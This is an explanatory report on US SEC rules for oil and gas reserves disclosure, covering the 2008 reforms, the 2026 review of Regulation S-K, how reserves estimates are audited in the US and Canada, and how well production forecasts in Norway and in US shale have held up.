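The new definition does not solve the problem that Harrell and Cronquist described. The example field has 90.5 million barrels in place, a P90 of 13.6 million and a central estimate of 22.6 million. A company that runs a simulation must book 13.6 million barrels. A company that works deterministically might choose a cautious recovery factor of 19% and book 17 million with what it considers a high degree of confidence. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the field has a little less than an 80% chance of producing that much, but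 the rule sets no minimum probability for deterministic estimates.

The rule is stricter about company totals. A company must add up its estimates for separate fields by simple arithmetic, even if it calculated each one probabilistically. For the ten fields in the earlier example, the company would report 136 million barrels instead of the combined P90 of about 198 million. Eight of the companies and engineers who wrote to the SEC supported this limit, which was also recommended in the industry's own system.

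### Reliable technology

The new rule drops the old list of required tests. It allows any method, including a computer model, if field tests in the formation being evaluated or an analogous one have shown that the method gives consistent and repeatable results.

The SEC also defined when a company can use one reservoir as an analogy to support proved reserves in another. Both must belong to the same geological formation and have a similar structure. Their rock must have been laid down in the same kind of environment, and the same force must drive out the oil. The analogous reservoir's properties, taken together, must be no better than those of the reservoir the company is estimating, so a company cannot use its best field to justify an optimistic estimate for a poorer one.

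Everyone who commented on reliable technology supported the general idea, but several objected to two conditions the SEC had proposed. One required the method to be "widely accepted". ExxonMobil, Shell, Total and Chesapeake, an American gas producer, pointed out that this would exclude methods a company had developed and tested privately. The SEC dropped the condition.

The other condition was that the method must have led to correct conclusions in at least 90% of its applications. Ryder Scott, Shell, the EIA and others said companies would find this hard to verify and to keep verifying. For example, a method that had correctly predicted the results of 18 wells out of 20 would pass at exactly 90%. If it failed at the next well, its record would fall to 18 out of 21, or 86%, and the company might have to remove every barrel that depended on it. The SEC accepted the objection and dropped this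 condition too.

The objection was reasonable, but the SEC could have required companies to publish a method's success rate without setting a pass mark. Instead, it requires only a concise summary of the methods used, and only when a company first reports reserves to the SEC or makes a material addition to them. In the SEC's example, the company says it used seismic data, tests and readings from boreholes, and rock samples. An investor can learn almost nothing from that about how often the combination has been right. The SEC's staff can ask for the supporting evidence, so the real check takes place in correspondence between the company and the regulator.

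The new rule also changed how far from a well a company could claim reserves. For undrilled land at any distance, it required reasonable certainty instead of "certainty". It also replaced "drilling units" with "development spacing areas", because many countries have no official drilling units. Both changes would have helped Norsk Hydro justify using its seismic evidence at Ormen Lange. They might not have brought the partners' figures closer together, because each company would still have decided for itself what its surveys showed.

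These changes make less difference to a project with no customers. With reliable technology, the company in the earlier gas field example might satisfy the geological requirements for all 1,500 billion cubic feet instead of 600 billion. It still could not book any of the gas without a buyer, an approved project and financing.

Most of the reserves Shell overstated would also have failed the new rule, for similar reasons. It might have allowed some of the reserves that were too far from a well or depended on unproven recovery methods, but those two groups came to only 340 million boe, or 8% of the correction.

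### Averaging the price

The price of oil in 2008 shows why companies disliked using a single day. These are approximate prices in dollars a barrel for West Texas Intermediate, the main American benchmark crude, on the first trading day of each month:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 102 | 101 | 113 | 128 | 141 | 125 | 110 | 99 | 64 | 49 |

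They add up to 1,221, so the average is about $102. On December 31 the price was about $45.

Suppose a well produces 100,000 barrels in its first year and 10% less each year after that, as in the earlier examples, and costs $2 million a year to run. At the year-end price of $45 a barrel, it covers its costs for eight years, until output falls below about 44,000 barrels a year, so its reserves are about 570,000 barrels. At $102, it can run for 16 years and has reserves of about 815,000 barrels. Using the year-end price would have cut its reserves by 30%, even though the well hadn't changed.

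The average is steadier but no better as a forecast. On the last day of 2008, a company using it would have assumed it could sell oil for more than twice the market price. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, opposed averaging because price swings are part of the economics of the business. It preferred futures prices, which buyers and sellers agree on today for later delivery. The accounting firms Deloitte and Grant Thornton also argued for futures prices or managers' own forecasts, which companies use when they plan.

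ExxonMobil, Ryder Scott and others replied that futures prices do not exist for every region and that adjusting them to local conditions takes judgment. The SEC agreed with them because it wanted reserve quantities that could be compared across companies, rather than a measure of the reserves' value. Requiring past prices reduces the effect of a company's optimism about the market on the reserves it reports. The requirement also ruled out the planning prices that Shell, ExxonMobil and Chevron had used.

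Most of the remaining argument was about which days to average. The SEC had proposed the last day of each month. Apache and Shell objected that traders often close out their positions then, which can distort prices. Many companies wanted the 12 months to end in September so they would have more time to prepare their reports. In 2008, that would have left out nearly all of the autumn's price collapse. First-of-month prices were a compromise that gave companies an extra month and still covered the fiscal year.

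The SEC had also proposed using the average price for disclosure while keeping the year-end price for accounting. Companies would have had to calculate their reserves twice, and everyone who commented on the idea opposed it. The SEC dropped the idea and applied the average to its full cost accounting rules as well. In January 2010, the FASB changed its own standard to match, so the standardized measure now uses the average.

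The SEC acknowledged a drawback to using one price. Full cost accounting limits the spending that a company can carry as an asset, and the limit is based largely on the value of proved reserves. The average price lags behind the market, so when prices are falling a company may postpone a write-down that the year-end price would have forced, and when prices are rising it may have to take one that the year-end price would have avoided.

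Companies may add a table showing how their reserves would change at other prices, as long as they state their assumptions. The CFA Institute wanted a standard test with a 10% price change. The SEC instead let each company choose its own scenarios, which makes the tables less useful for comparing companies.

### Plans to drill within five years

A company can count an undrilled location only if it has adopted a plan to drill there within five years, unless "specific circumstances" justify a longer period. Suppose a shale producer has 400 undrilled locations that would each yield 500,000 barrels, and it plans to drill 50 a year. It can count 250 of them, or 125 million barrels. If it cuts its plan to 30 a year, it can count only 150, or 75 million barrels, even though the rock and the oil price haven't changed.

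The proposed rule had allowed a period longer than five years only in "unusual" circumstances. Fifteen companies and other commenters objected that large projects, remote fields and oil sands normally take longer than that. The Society of Petroleum Engineers pointed out that the industry's system used the word "specific". The SEC adopted that word and said it had never meant to exclude projects that typically take longer. This makes the exception considerably wider, because companies can cite specific circumstances for almost any project.

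Companies must also tell investors each year how much of their proved reserves is undeveloped, what they spent on developing it and how much they converted to developed reserves. If large amounts in one field or country have stayed undeveloped for five years or more, they must explain why. Under the new rule, Shell should have left Gorgon's undrilled gas out of its proved total from the start, because it had no firm plan to develop it. If Shell had booked the gas anyway, it would eventually have had to explain the delay to investors.

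The SEC originally wanted a table covering five years of conversions and the investment behind them. Companies said it would be expensive to prepare and could mislead, because the spending on a project often comes years before its reserves count as developed. Three US senators, Robert Menendez, Russell Feingold and Bernard Sanders, wanted both the table and the companies' development plans, so that investors would know whether companies meant to develop the federal land they held. The American producers Chesapeake, Devon and Newfield answered that publishing their plans would help competitors and invite lawsuits if the plans changed.

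The SEC dropped the table in favor of a written account and did not require the plans. It argued that past conversions can be verified, while forecasts might lead companies to exaggerate what they could do. A company's record is harder to inflate than a forecast, but it is little help in judging a new company or a first project in a new region.

### The commercial tests

The final rule also dealt with part of the dispute over staff guidance. Before a company can report reserves of any class, it must have, or reasonably expect to have, the legal right to produce, a market for the product, a way of delivering it, and all the necessary permits and financing. For proved reserves, the project must have begun, or the operator must be reasonably certain that it will begin within a reasonable time.

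The rule now requires evidence that a license renewal is reasonably certain. That evidence could presumably be a legal right to renew, as well as the track record SEC staff had asked for.

These requirements went through public comment and a vote of the Commission, so a company can no longer dismiss them as the opinions of two engineers. They still leave room for argument, because "a reasonable expectation of a market" is fairly close to the "expectation of availability of markets" in Shell's old guidelines. But the rules also require reasonable certainty that the project will go ahead, and that requirement would have excluded Gorgon from the proved class.

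### Probable and possible reserves

Companies may now report probable and possible reserves in their filings. The definitions follow the industry's, including its probability thresholds of 50% for probable reserves and 10% for possible reserves. Evolution Petroleum thought 25% would be more meaningful than 10%, but the SEC preferred to match the industry.

The CFA Institute, Ryder Scott and Shell were among those who supported letting companies disclose probable and possible reserves, saying it would give investors a fuller picture of what a company owned. Apache, Devon and Eni thought the figures would confuse investors, because companies calculated them in such varied ways. ExxonMobil and Total could accept voluntary reporting but worried about lawsuits. The SEC noted that many companies already published these figures on their websites and in press releases, apparently without confusing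 the market.

A company that reports probable or possible reserves must divide them into developed and undeveloped reserves, give the same geographic detail as for proved reserves, and explain how uncertain they are. But reporting them is optional, so a company can leave them out if the range of estimates would look bad, and an investor can't tell whether it did so for that reason or because its lawyers were cautious.

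The SEC kept its ban on disclosing less certain quantities, such as those the industry classifies as contingent and prospective resources. Davis Polk, the law firm that had investigated Shell, argued that clear disclosure would prevent misunderstanding. Another law firm, Shearman & Sterling, warned that the ban might encourage companies to incorporate abroad. The SEC still considered these quantities too speculative. It allows an exception in mergers, when a company has already shown its estimates to a potential buyer and its shareholders would otherwise know less than the buyer.

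### Oil sands, shale and coal

The old rule did not count extracting oil from sands, shale and coal as oil and gas production. That made sense in 1978, but by 2008 unconventional sources supplied 45% of US natural gas, according to figures that two industry groups gave the SEC. The new rule defines oil and gas production by the product a company sells rather than by how the company extracts it.

Canada's oil sands contain bitumen, a form of petroleum that is solid or nearly solid in the ground. Some companies sell the bitumen, and others first process it into synthetic crude oil. The SEC had proposed to judge both kinds of company by the economics of the raw bitumen. Apache, the Canadian company Nexen and others objected that a company with its own processing plant decides whether to mine based on the price of synthetic oil.

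Suppose mining bitumen costs $30 a barrel and processing it costs another $20. If bitumen sells for $25 and synthetic oil for $60, a company that only mines loses $5 a barrel, while one that also processes makes $10, ignoring loss of volume. Under the final rule, the same deposit can therefore count as reserves for the second company but not the first. Companies must report synthetic oil and gas in separate columns, because these products usually cost more to produce and are more vulnerable to a fall in prices.

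### Why the SEC kept its own definition

Many companies and engineers had asked the SEC to adopt the Petroleum Resources Management System, which the engineering societies had published in 2007. Others suggested Canada's securities rule, which had been in use since 2003, or a classification the United Nations was developing. The SEC borrowed from the first two. It described the industry's system as primarily a management tool and found the Canadian wording often better suited to regulation.

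The SEC departed from the industry's system mainly where it thought flexibility would make companies harder to compare. Engineers using the industry's system could choose among several price assumptions, while the SEC wanted everyone to use historical prices. The industry also required a project to be "commercial", which depends on the return each company requires. If a field would earn 8% a year, a company that requires 7% would report reserves there, but one that requires 12% would not. StatoilHydro, the Norwegian oil company, supported the commercial test. The SEC instead chose "economically producible", which requires only that revenue exceed costs, so both companies would report the reserves.

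The SEC also declined to copy the engineers' long glossary because it would have had to keep the copy up to date. It told companies to use common industry definitions where its own rule had none. This keeps the legal definition stable when the societies revise their system, as they did in 2018, but companies that also report under that system may have to keep two sets of figures.

The SEC narrowed one other proposal and dropped another after complaints about cost and secrecy. The first would have required companies to disclose reserves for each country with at least 15% of their total and each field or geological basin with at least 10%. Companies said that field figures would weaken their position when they sold property, and that some governments prohibited publication. The SEC kept only the country figures, with an exception where local law forbids them. The proposal it dropped would have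 required companies to report shale-type deposits separately from conventional ones, which was difficult because some fields contain both.

The SEC required companies to disclose information about the engineers in charge of their reserves estimates and to provide a summary report from any outside firm they said they had used, but it stopped short of requiring them to hire one. A "W. van de Vijver", presumably Shell's former head of exploration and production, was among those who wrote to the SEC to oppose such a requirement.

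The SEC had estimated that the new disclosures would take each company 35 hours a year. Several large oil companies estimated 10,000 to 15,000 hours, including the initial work of changing their systems, and told the SEC's staff that the continuing burden would be about a third of that. The SEC added 100 hours to its estimate. It pointed out that some of these companies had up to 10,000 times the reserves of the median company, so their estimates were a poor guide to the burden on other companies.

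### The 2026 review

The 2008 rules are still in force, but the SEC is reconsidering how much companies should have to report. Its chairman is now Paul Atkins, who as a commissioner in 2005 had criticized enforcement based on staff pronouncements. On January 13, 2026, he opened a review of Regulation S-K, which covers most of what companies must disclose outside their accounts, including the oil and gas tables. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complained about how much the regulation had grown and said he wanted companies to report only information that a reasonable investor would consider important.

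The American Petroleum Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, responded on April 13, the last day for comments. It made these requests:

| Current requirement | What the institute asked for |
|---|---|
| Tables of wells drilled, work in progress, total wells and acreage | Remove them or make them optional |
| Commitments to deliver fixed quantities of oil or gas | Delete the requirement |
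| Separate columns for synthetic oil and gas | Allow companies to combine them with ordinary oil and gas if they make up less than 15% of proved reserves |
| Reserves by geographic area | Allow companies to combine areas that each hold less than 15% |
| Standardized measure | Simplify it, eliminate it or replace it with broader principles |

The institute's case against the well tables is fairly strong. When companies drilled single exploratory wells, investors could learn something about risk and spending from the number of wells. A modern shale producer drills continuously, often with several long horizontal wells from one site. Its results depend more on the rock and the wells' length and design than on their number. Companies had raised a similar objection in 2008, when the SEC dropped its plans to require more detail but kept the existing requirements. The institute says managers seldom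 use these tables and prepare them only to comply with the rules.

The American Petroleum Institute's case against the standardized measure is weaker. It argues that the measure swings with commodity prices, relies on prescribed assumptions and does not reflect how managers judge their assets. All of that is true, but a prescribed formula also prevents managers from choosing flattering assumptions. The measure can also add information that quantities alone do not, as when it showed that the barrels Shell removed were worth much less than average. Removing the measure might require action by the FASB, whose accounting standard contains it, unless the SEC overruled the board as it did in 1978.

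The institute did not ask for changes to the definition of proved reserves, the average price, the five-year rule or the annual report on undeveloped reserves. It listed proved reserves, including undeveloped ones, among the things investors look at.

The SEC does not appear to have proposed anything on oil and gas reserves since then. Haughey's *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026) lists the main proposals for public companies as of September 1, and none dealt with reserves. Wider disclosure changes were still only on the agenda, and Haughey thought they were unlikely before mid-2027 (the alert prints "mid-2017", evidently a slip). On November 13, the SEC proposed changes to another part of Regulation S-K, which Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) describes as revisions to the rules on executive and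 director pay.

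## Who checks the petroleum engineers?

The SEC lets a company estimate its own reserves and does not require an outside check. Many companies hire an engineering firm to check them anyway. A company's financial auditors look at part of the engineers' work, and SEC staff review its filings. Companies differ widely in how much of their estimates anyone has checked.

### What companies disclose about their own engineers

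Item 1202(a)(7) of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe the internal controls it uses in estimating reserves. The company must also give the qualifications of the technical person mainly responsible for overseeing the estimates, who may be an employee. The rule, as given in eCFR's *Disclosure of reserves*, sets no minimum qualification and requires no particular control. A company whose only reserves auditor worked part-time for the managers he audited, as Shell's did, could comply by describing that arrangement accurately.

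The SEC had proposed a stricter version in 2008. It listed qualifications and safeguards for objectivity, and would have required companies to disclose whether the person in charge met them. Thirteen commenters opposed this and five supported it. Many opponents thought the requirement would cover every engineer who worked on an estimate, which the SEC had not intended. Others made the better objections that licensing rules differ widely between countries and that managers are already responsible for internal controls. The SEC decided that a fixed list might be too rigid and settled for a general description of the controls, which cannot show an investor whether they work.

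### Why outside review is optional

The SEC also asked whether companies should have to hire an independent engineer to prepare or audit their estimates. It cited 23 letters against the idea. Most came from oil companies, but the CFA Institute, whose members use the figures, also opposed it. Some opponents argued that companies' own staff, particularly at large firms, were generally better placed to make the estimates. Others said there were too few qualified outside engineers to do the extra work. The SEC agreed with both arguments.

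Staff who work on a field every day probably know it best, so it makes sense for them to prepare the estimate, but it still needs checking. Shell's staff knew that Gorgon had no customer, and the company still booked its gas as proved reserves. The shortage of engineers was a more serious problem, although the SEC could have phased the requirement in or limited it to each company's largest fields.

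If a company says that an outside engineer prepared or audited its estimates, Item 1202(a)(8) requires the company to file a report signed by that engineer. The report must give the share of the company's reserves it covers, the methods and economic assumptions, and a summary of the conclusions. Evolution Petroleum and Petro-Canada wanted to describe the findings in their own words, because the reports can contain sensitive information. Another commenter warned that companies might then misrepresent the findings. The SEC still required a report from the engineer but allowed it to be short.

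Some of the required wording is easy to copy. The item requires a statement that the assumptions, data, methods and procedures "are appropriate for the purpose served by the report". In its report on the Chesapeake Granite Wash Trust's reserves at the end of 2019, the engineering consultancy SIS wrote that its own were "appropriate for the purpose of this report". The report's specific details are more useful, including its coverage of all the trust's proved reserves and the name of the lead evaluator.

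Companies usually keep the full reports confidential. Even a company in litigation can have trouble getting them, so an ordinary investor has little chance. Goodnight Midstream's *Expedited Motion for Reconsideration* (2024) describes one attempt, in a dispute before New Mexico's oil regulator. Goodnight, which disposes of oilfield wastewater, had subpoenaed the reserves reports of Empire, an oil producer. Empire had estimated that "270 million barrels or more" of leftover oil could come out of one rock formation, and Goodnight wanted to know whether Empire had told the SEC and its banks the same thing. Empire could honestly have given them different figures, since not all recoverable oil counts as reserves. The regulator's chairman refused the request because he thought it concerned Empire's finances, and Goodnight asked him to reconsider.

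The duty to file also depends on whether the company chooses to mention the outside engineer in its filings. Suppose an engineer concludes that a company's reserves estimate is 20% too high. If the company does not mention the engineer, Item 1202(a)(8) does not require it to file anything, and under professional standards the engineer should keep the client's information confidential. The company would still break the law by knowingly reporting false reserves, but investors would have no sign that the engineer had disagreed.

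### Estimates, audits and process reviews

A company can hire an outside engineering firm to do three quite different jobs:

| Job | What the firm does | What the firm reports |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the estimate | Works out the reserves itself | Its own figures |
| Reserves audit | Reviews facts and assumptions behind the company's estimate | An opinion on the methods, data, thoroughness and classification, and on whether the quantities are reasonable |
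| Process review | Examines the company's procedures and controls | An opinion on the procedures and controls, but not on the quantities |

A company with excellent procedures could pass a process review and still report the wrong number of barrels. The Society of Petroleum Engineers warns against presenting such a review as equivalent to an audit. One person who wrote to the SEC feared that any mention of a process review would give investors a false sense of security. The SEC allowed companies to mention these reviews but required those that did to file the reviewer's report.

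Even a reserves audit may be only a partial check. The SEC defines an audit as a review of "certain of the pertinent facts" behind the estimate. It had proposed requiring audits to examine at least 80% of the reserves they were said to cover. The Canadian producer Talisman objected that it audited its fields in rotation, and the SEC dropped the threshold, reasoning that the filed report would state the percentage. If a company audits a fifth of its reserves each year, an auditor eventually reviews every field, but an error can remain in the total for almost five years before anyone outside the company looks at it.

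### The engineers' own standards

Harrell's *SPE Estimating and Auditing Standards* dates the Society of Petroleum Engineers' first standards for estimating and auditing reserves to 1977, a year before the SEC defined proved reserves. Under the 2019 version, which Goodnight Midstream attached to its motion, an auditor normally needs a relevant degree or a professional license and at least ten years' experience in petroleum engineering or geology, including five years with responsibility for estimating reserves. The standards are voluntary, and the society "imposes no sanctions" on engineers who do not use them.

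Outside auditors must be independent of the client. They may not own a material stake in it, borrow from it outside the ordinary course of business, serve as one of its directors or accept a fee that depends on their conclusions. The standards measure materiality against the auditor's net worth, so a large firm can hold a bigger stake than a small one. The client still chooses and pays the auditor. The listed conflicts do not include earning most of one's income from a single client, although an auditor in that position would have an obvious reason to avoid a disagreement.

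A company may also use its own employees as reserves auditors. Under the standards, these auditors should answer to senior management or the board, take no part in operating and investment decisions, and be free to report irregularities. The standards also suggest excluding them from bonus plans based on reserves. A company that keeps such plans for its reserves staff or managers should disclose them.

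### How errors can cancel out

Reserves auditors do not expect to reproduce a company's figures exactly. The society's guideline allows a tolerance of 10%, and auditors often apply it to the company's total. Large errors in different fields can therefore offset each other. Suppose a company has three fields:

| Field | Company's estimate, million barrels | Auditor's estimate, million barrels | Company's figure compared with the auditor's |
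|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 30 | 50% higher |
| B | 30 | 40 | 25% lower |
| C | 25 | 24 | 4% higher |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 6% higher |

The auditor can call the total reasonable even though the estimates for the two largest fields are badly wrong, so the auditor's opinion on the total is not a good guide to individual fields. If the company then sells field B, it will report 70 million barrels where the auditor would count 54 million, an excess of 30%.

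Testing the total makes some sense, because two competent engineers can easily differ by more than 10% on one field, and an investor owns a share of all the fields. But a tolerance that is reasonable for total reserves is very loose for the replacement ratio. Suppose a company produces 100 million barrels a year, and its auditor puts its reserves at 1,000 million barrels at the end of two successive years. The company has replaced exactly what it produced, so its replacement ratio is 100%. If it reports 1,000 million barrels the first year and 1,090 million the second, both totals pass, but its reported ratio is 190%.

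Shell's overstatement exceeded the tolerance. Its reported reserves for 2002 were 30% higher than the corrected figure, so an auditor who reviewed all of the company's reserves and applied the SEC's rule should have rejected the reported figure.

### What financial auditors cover

Reserves are outside the accounts that an accounting firm audits, but they affect figures that the firm does audit. In the earlier full cost accounting example, a higher reserves estimate cut the company's annual charge to $8 million. The accountants have to be satisfied with that charge, so they need some assurance about the estimate. Reserves also affect write-downs and the value of fields that a company buys.

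Accountants rarely know how to estimate reserves, so they rely on a specialist, usually the company's own engineer or a firm it has hired. The older US auditing standard required them to consider the specialist's qualifications and ties to the company, understand the methods and assumptions, and test the data the company supplied. Purvis (2017), a petroleum engineer, told fellow evaluators that new rules would require a much deeper review. He expected accountants to assess whether engineers' methods and assumptions were reasonable, and thought some outside engineering firms might have their own work audited.

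The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, adopted those rules in December 2018, effective for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2020. Accountants must now evaluate the specialist's methods and significant assumptions as well as test the company's data. They must do more work where the risk of a material error is higher or the company has more influence over the specialist.

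If a field is already producing, an accountant can do much of this checking without being an engineer. Production records show whether last year's forecast was right, and the company's accounts show what its wells cost to run. For an undrilled field, the accountant can ask to see the sales contract and the board's approval, but will struggle to judge the recovery factor.

### Miller Energy

Miller Energy Resources, a small oil company in Tennessee, bought oil and gas interests in Alaska during its 2010 fiscal year. It estimated that it paid about $4.5 million for them but reported them in its accounts at $480 million, according to CFO. The company listed its stock on the New York Stock Exchange, and by 2013 its market value was as much as $393 million.

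The accounting rules required Miller to record the assets at fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay. According to the SEC's 2015 order, the chief financial officer instead used a petroleum engineering firm's reserve report. The firm had prepared that report under the rules for supplementary disclosures, which prescribe a formula that is not meant to give a market price, so even an accurate report would have been the wrong basis for fair value.

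KPMG became Miller's auditor in 2011 and gave its accounts a clean opinion. The SEC (2017) found that the firm had not properly assessed the engagement's risks and that the Alaska assets were "grossly overstated". Fox Business' *KPMG Pays SEC $6.2 Million For Miller Energy Audit Failures* adds that, according to the SEC, KPMG had not staffed the audit properly. The firm paid a $1 million penalty, returned $4,675,680 in audit fees and paid $558,319 in interest. The partner in charge, John Riordan, paid $25,000 and accepted a suspension from auditing public companies. Neither KPMG nor Riordan admitted or denied the findings.

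KPMG's fees were slightly more than Miller had paid for the assets. An accountant could have asked, without understanding Alaskan geology, how a company could buy assets for $4.5 million and then value them at more than 100 times that price. Gorgon's missing sales contract was also a warning that a non-engineer could have followed up.

### Liability when a company sells shares

Outside engineers face more legal risk when a company sells shares to the public than when it files a routine annual report. To sell these shares, the company must file a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933. If it presents an outside engineer's reserves report in that statement, the SEC requires it to file the engineer's written consent. The same applies if the company incorporates an annual report containing the engineer's work into the registration statement, as many companies do.

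Under section 11 of the act, if an engineer consents to being named as an expert and the engineer's part of the document contains a material misstatement, people who bought the shares can sue the engineer without proving intent to deceive. The engineer has a defense if he or she investigated reasonably and then had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. Naming an expert also protects the company's directors. They normally have to show that they investigated what the document says, but for the expert's part they need only show that they had no reasonable grounds to disbelieve it.

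This gives the engineer a strong reason to be careful, but a wrong estimate is not enough to win a lawsuit. Estimates are opinions, and the US Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it proves wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they reached it. An engineer who estimated 13.6 million barrels for a field that yielded 10 million would probably not be liable for the error alone, but might be for leaving out a failed test well.

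When the SEC was writing the 2008 rules, two commenters thought it odd to require such detail about reserves experts but not about other experts. The SEC answered that liability and disclosure had different purposes. It wanted investors to know who was responsible for a highly technical estimate, even if that person was an employee and the company had not presented anyone as an expert.

### The SEC's own reviewers

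The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. The SEC's few petroleum engineers cannot recalculate every company's reserves. They look for problems in companies' disclosures, send questions and can ask for supporting data.

The petroleum engineer John Lee was an academic fellow at the SEC when it adopted the 2008 rules. Lee (2014) lists the main issues that SEC staff later raised with companies, including the share of undeveloped reserves that a company develops each year, locations that take more than five years to develop, and locations more than one well spacing from a producing well. A reviewer can find many such problems by comparing a company's own figures. For example, a company that develops 8% of its undeveloped reserves each year would need more than 12 years to develop them all, which is hard to reconcile with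 a plan to drill within five. This kind of review is much less likely to reveal that an engineer has overestimated the rock's porosity.

### Independent evaluators in Canada

Canada requires the outside review that the SEC made optional. Its National Instrument 51-101, as consolidated by the Ontario Securities Commission (2023), requires a statement of reserves from the company, a report on it by an independent evaluator or auditor, and a report by the company's managers and directors. Companies file these when they list their shares and then every year, according to the Toronto Stock Exchange's *Technical Guide to Listing*.

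The regulators also prescribe what the independent engineer must sign, in the Manitoba Securities Commission's *Form 51-101F2* and its equivalents in other provinces. According to a passage in Law Insider's *Examples of Form 51-101F2 in a sentence*, they do not accept "negative assurance", where the engineer writes only that nothing suggested the figures were wrong. The directors' report must confirm that directors met the engineer and asked whether anything had restricted the work. At Shell, by contrast, the outside directors depended on managers to tell them about bad audits.

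Canadian regulators can grant exemptions, and have allowed some large producers to rely on their own staff. To that extent, they share the SEC's view that large companies can estimate their own reserves. The Canadian rule at least stops smaller companies from keeping quiet about an engineer who disagrees.

### Named experts in mining

The SEC chose a different approach for mining companies, in rules that appeared in the Federal Register (2018). A mining company must base its reserves on the work of a "qualified person", who needs at least five years' relevant experience and membership in a recognized professional organization. That person may be an employee. The rules compare with those for oil and gas as follows:

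| | US oil and gas | Canadian oil and gas | US mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Optional | Required, unless the regulator grants an exemption | Optional |
| Minimum qualifications | None in the SEC's rule | Suitable experience and membership in a professional body | Five years' relevant experience and membership in a professional body |
| Who signs | An outside engineer, if the company says it used one | An independent evaluator or auditor | A qualified person, or in some cases that person's firm |
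| What the company files | A description of its controls, and any outside engineer's report | An independent report every year | A technical summary for each important property when it first reports reserves there or changes them materially |

Managers may still pressure an employee who signs a mining report, and the Canadian rule does more to prevent this. But the mining rule makes a particular person or firm answerable for the reserves at each important property. If the SEC had applied a similar rule to oil companies in 1997, Shell would have needed a qualified engineer to sign for its Gorgon booking, which Davis Polk could not trace to anyone.

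## How well have reserves estimates held up?

Estimates of proved reserves can be tested against what fields later produce. If "proved" means 90% confidence, about nine in ten fields should produce at least their proved reserves. Out of 50 unrelated fields, about five should fall short, and the chance of ten or more falling short is only about one in 40.

Most fields produce for decades, so it takes a long time to learn how much oil or gas they will yield. Revisions give an earlier indication of whether estimates are sound, because a cautious estimate should rise more often than it falls as new wells add information. The example field has proved reserves of 13.6 million barrels and a central estimate of 22.6 million, so a typical field like it should gain about 9 million proved barrels over its life. Company totals should rise even more reliably, because gains in many fields outweigh losses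 in a few. This test excludes revisions caused by price, because engineers must use the SEC's price even if they disagree with it.

Outsiders cannot check US proved reserves field by field, because companies report them by country. The best evidence on whether petroleum engineers' probabilities are right comes from production forecasts, which estimate output year by year. Unlike proved reserves, a forecast's central figure is not meant to be cautious. A forecast can therefore be too high even when the proved reserves of the same field are sound.

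### Production forecasts in Norway

Norway's government asks oil companies for a production forecast when they decide to develop a field. The forecast includes a mean, a low figure (P90) and a high figure (P10). Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, obtained these confidential forecasts and compared them with actual output. Of the 85 fields approved between 1995 and 2017, 56 had usable oil forecasts, and 32 of those had ranges that the researchers could test over the first four years of production:

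| Actual production | Share of fields if forecasts were unbiased | Actual share of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 10% | 59% |
| Between the low and high figures | 80% | 31% |
| Above the high figure | 10% | 10% |

Production fell short of the mean forecast in 84% of the fields, and in about 30% it was less than half that forecast. Projects began producing 202 days late on average, but these delays do not explain the shortfall, because each forecast was shifted to the year when production actually began.

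The method may exaggerate how overconfident the companies were. Norway's early guidelines did not specify probabilities for the low and high figures, so some companies may have meant a narrower range. The researchers also combined the yearly ranges as if each year's error were independent. If the typical error is 10 units a year, the typical four-year error is 20 units when the years are independent, but 40 when every year misses by the same amount in the same direction. A field with poor rock usually produces less than forecast every year, so the companies' true four-year ranges were probably wider than the ones in the test. However, the results changed little when the researchers used periods of two to seven years, and neither problem affects the comparison with the mean.

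The forecasts improved for a while, then got worse again. On a smoothed average, production fell short of forecasts by about 51% for fields approved in 1996. The shortfall had disappeared by 2008 but was back to 51% by 2017. The newest fields, however, had only one to three years of production. Over the same period, the number of papers published each year on probabilistic production forecasting grew more than sixfold.

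From the sixth year on, the fields' average output exceeded the forecasts, and after 20 years total production was close to what companies had predicted. But much of this improvement came from extra wells and other investment that the original plans had not included. For example, a company might expect 40 million barrels in the first four years and 60 million afterward, but get 25 million and then 70 million. Its estimate of total recovery would be only about 5% too high, but the project would be worth much less than expected because more of the oil would arrive late.

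The consultant Anders Wittemann found a smaller bias in reserves estimates for about 40 Norwegian fields that had started producing since 2010. On average, the estimates in the development plans were almost 20% higher than those made after production began, according to *BAD NEWS* (Carstens, 2021). Correcting for an error of that size would lower the example field's central estimate from 22.6 million barrels to about 19 million, still well above its proved reserves of 13.6 million.

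Some estimates were off by much more than the average. GEO ExPro's *The size of small fields tends to be overestimated* reports that the largest downward revisions were mainly for fields with less than 100 million boe. Companies cut their estimates for five of these fields, including Oselvar and Brynhild, by at least 60%. A 60% cut would bring the example field down to 9 million barrels, so even its proved reserves would have been too high. Wittemann suggested that companies had not drilled enough wells in the small fields before approving them.

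Forecasts outside Norway have had similar problems. In 2011, Nandurdikar and Wallace found that nearly 150 major oil and gas projects had delivered only 75% of their forecast production, according to *Production Forecasting Optimism*. Projects with known underground problems delivered 55%.

Engineers can correct for a bias once they have measured it. Bratvold and his coauthors recommend reference class forecasting, which adjusts a new forecast according to how similar past forecasts turned out. If comparable fields produced 75% of what their engineers predicted, a forecast of 100 million barrels becomes 75 million, with a range as wide as the past errors. On Norwegian data, such an adjustment raised the share of results that fell inside the range meant to contain 80% of them from 33% to 77%. Ryder Scott's *Recent studies measure bias* (2020) described the method to reserves engineers and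 warned that automated estimates can carry the biases of the people who choose their assumptions.

### Forecasts for shale wells

In January 2019, The Wall Street Journal's *Fracking's Secret Problem* compared what shale companies had told investors their wells would produce with independent projections based on the wells' output so far. It covered about 16,000 wells operated by 29 large producers in Texas and North Dakota. About two-thirds of the companies' projections from 2014 to 2017 looked too high, according to the newspaper as quoted in DeSmog's *Fracked Shale Oil Wells Drying Up Faster than Predicted* (2019). Together, the companies were on track to produce nearly 10% less than they had forecast, a shortfall of almost a billion barrels over 30 years.

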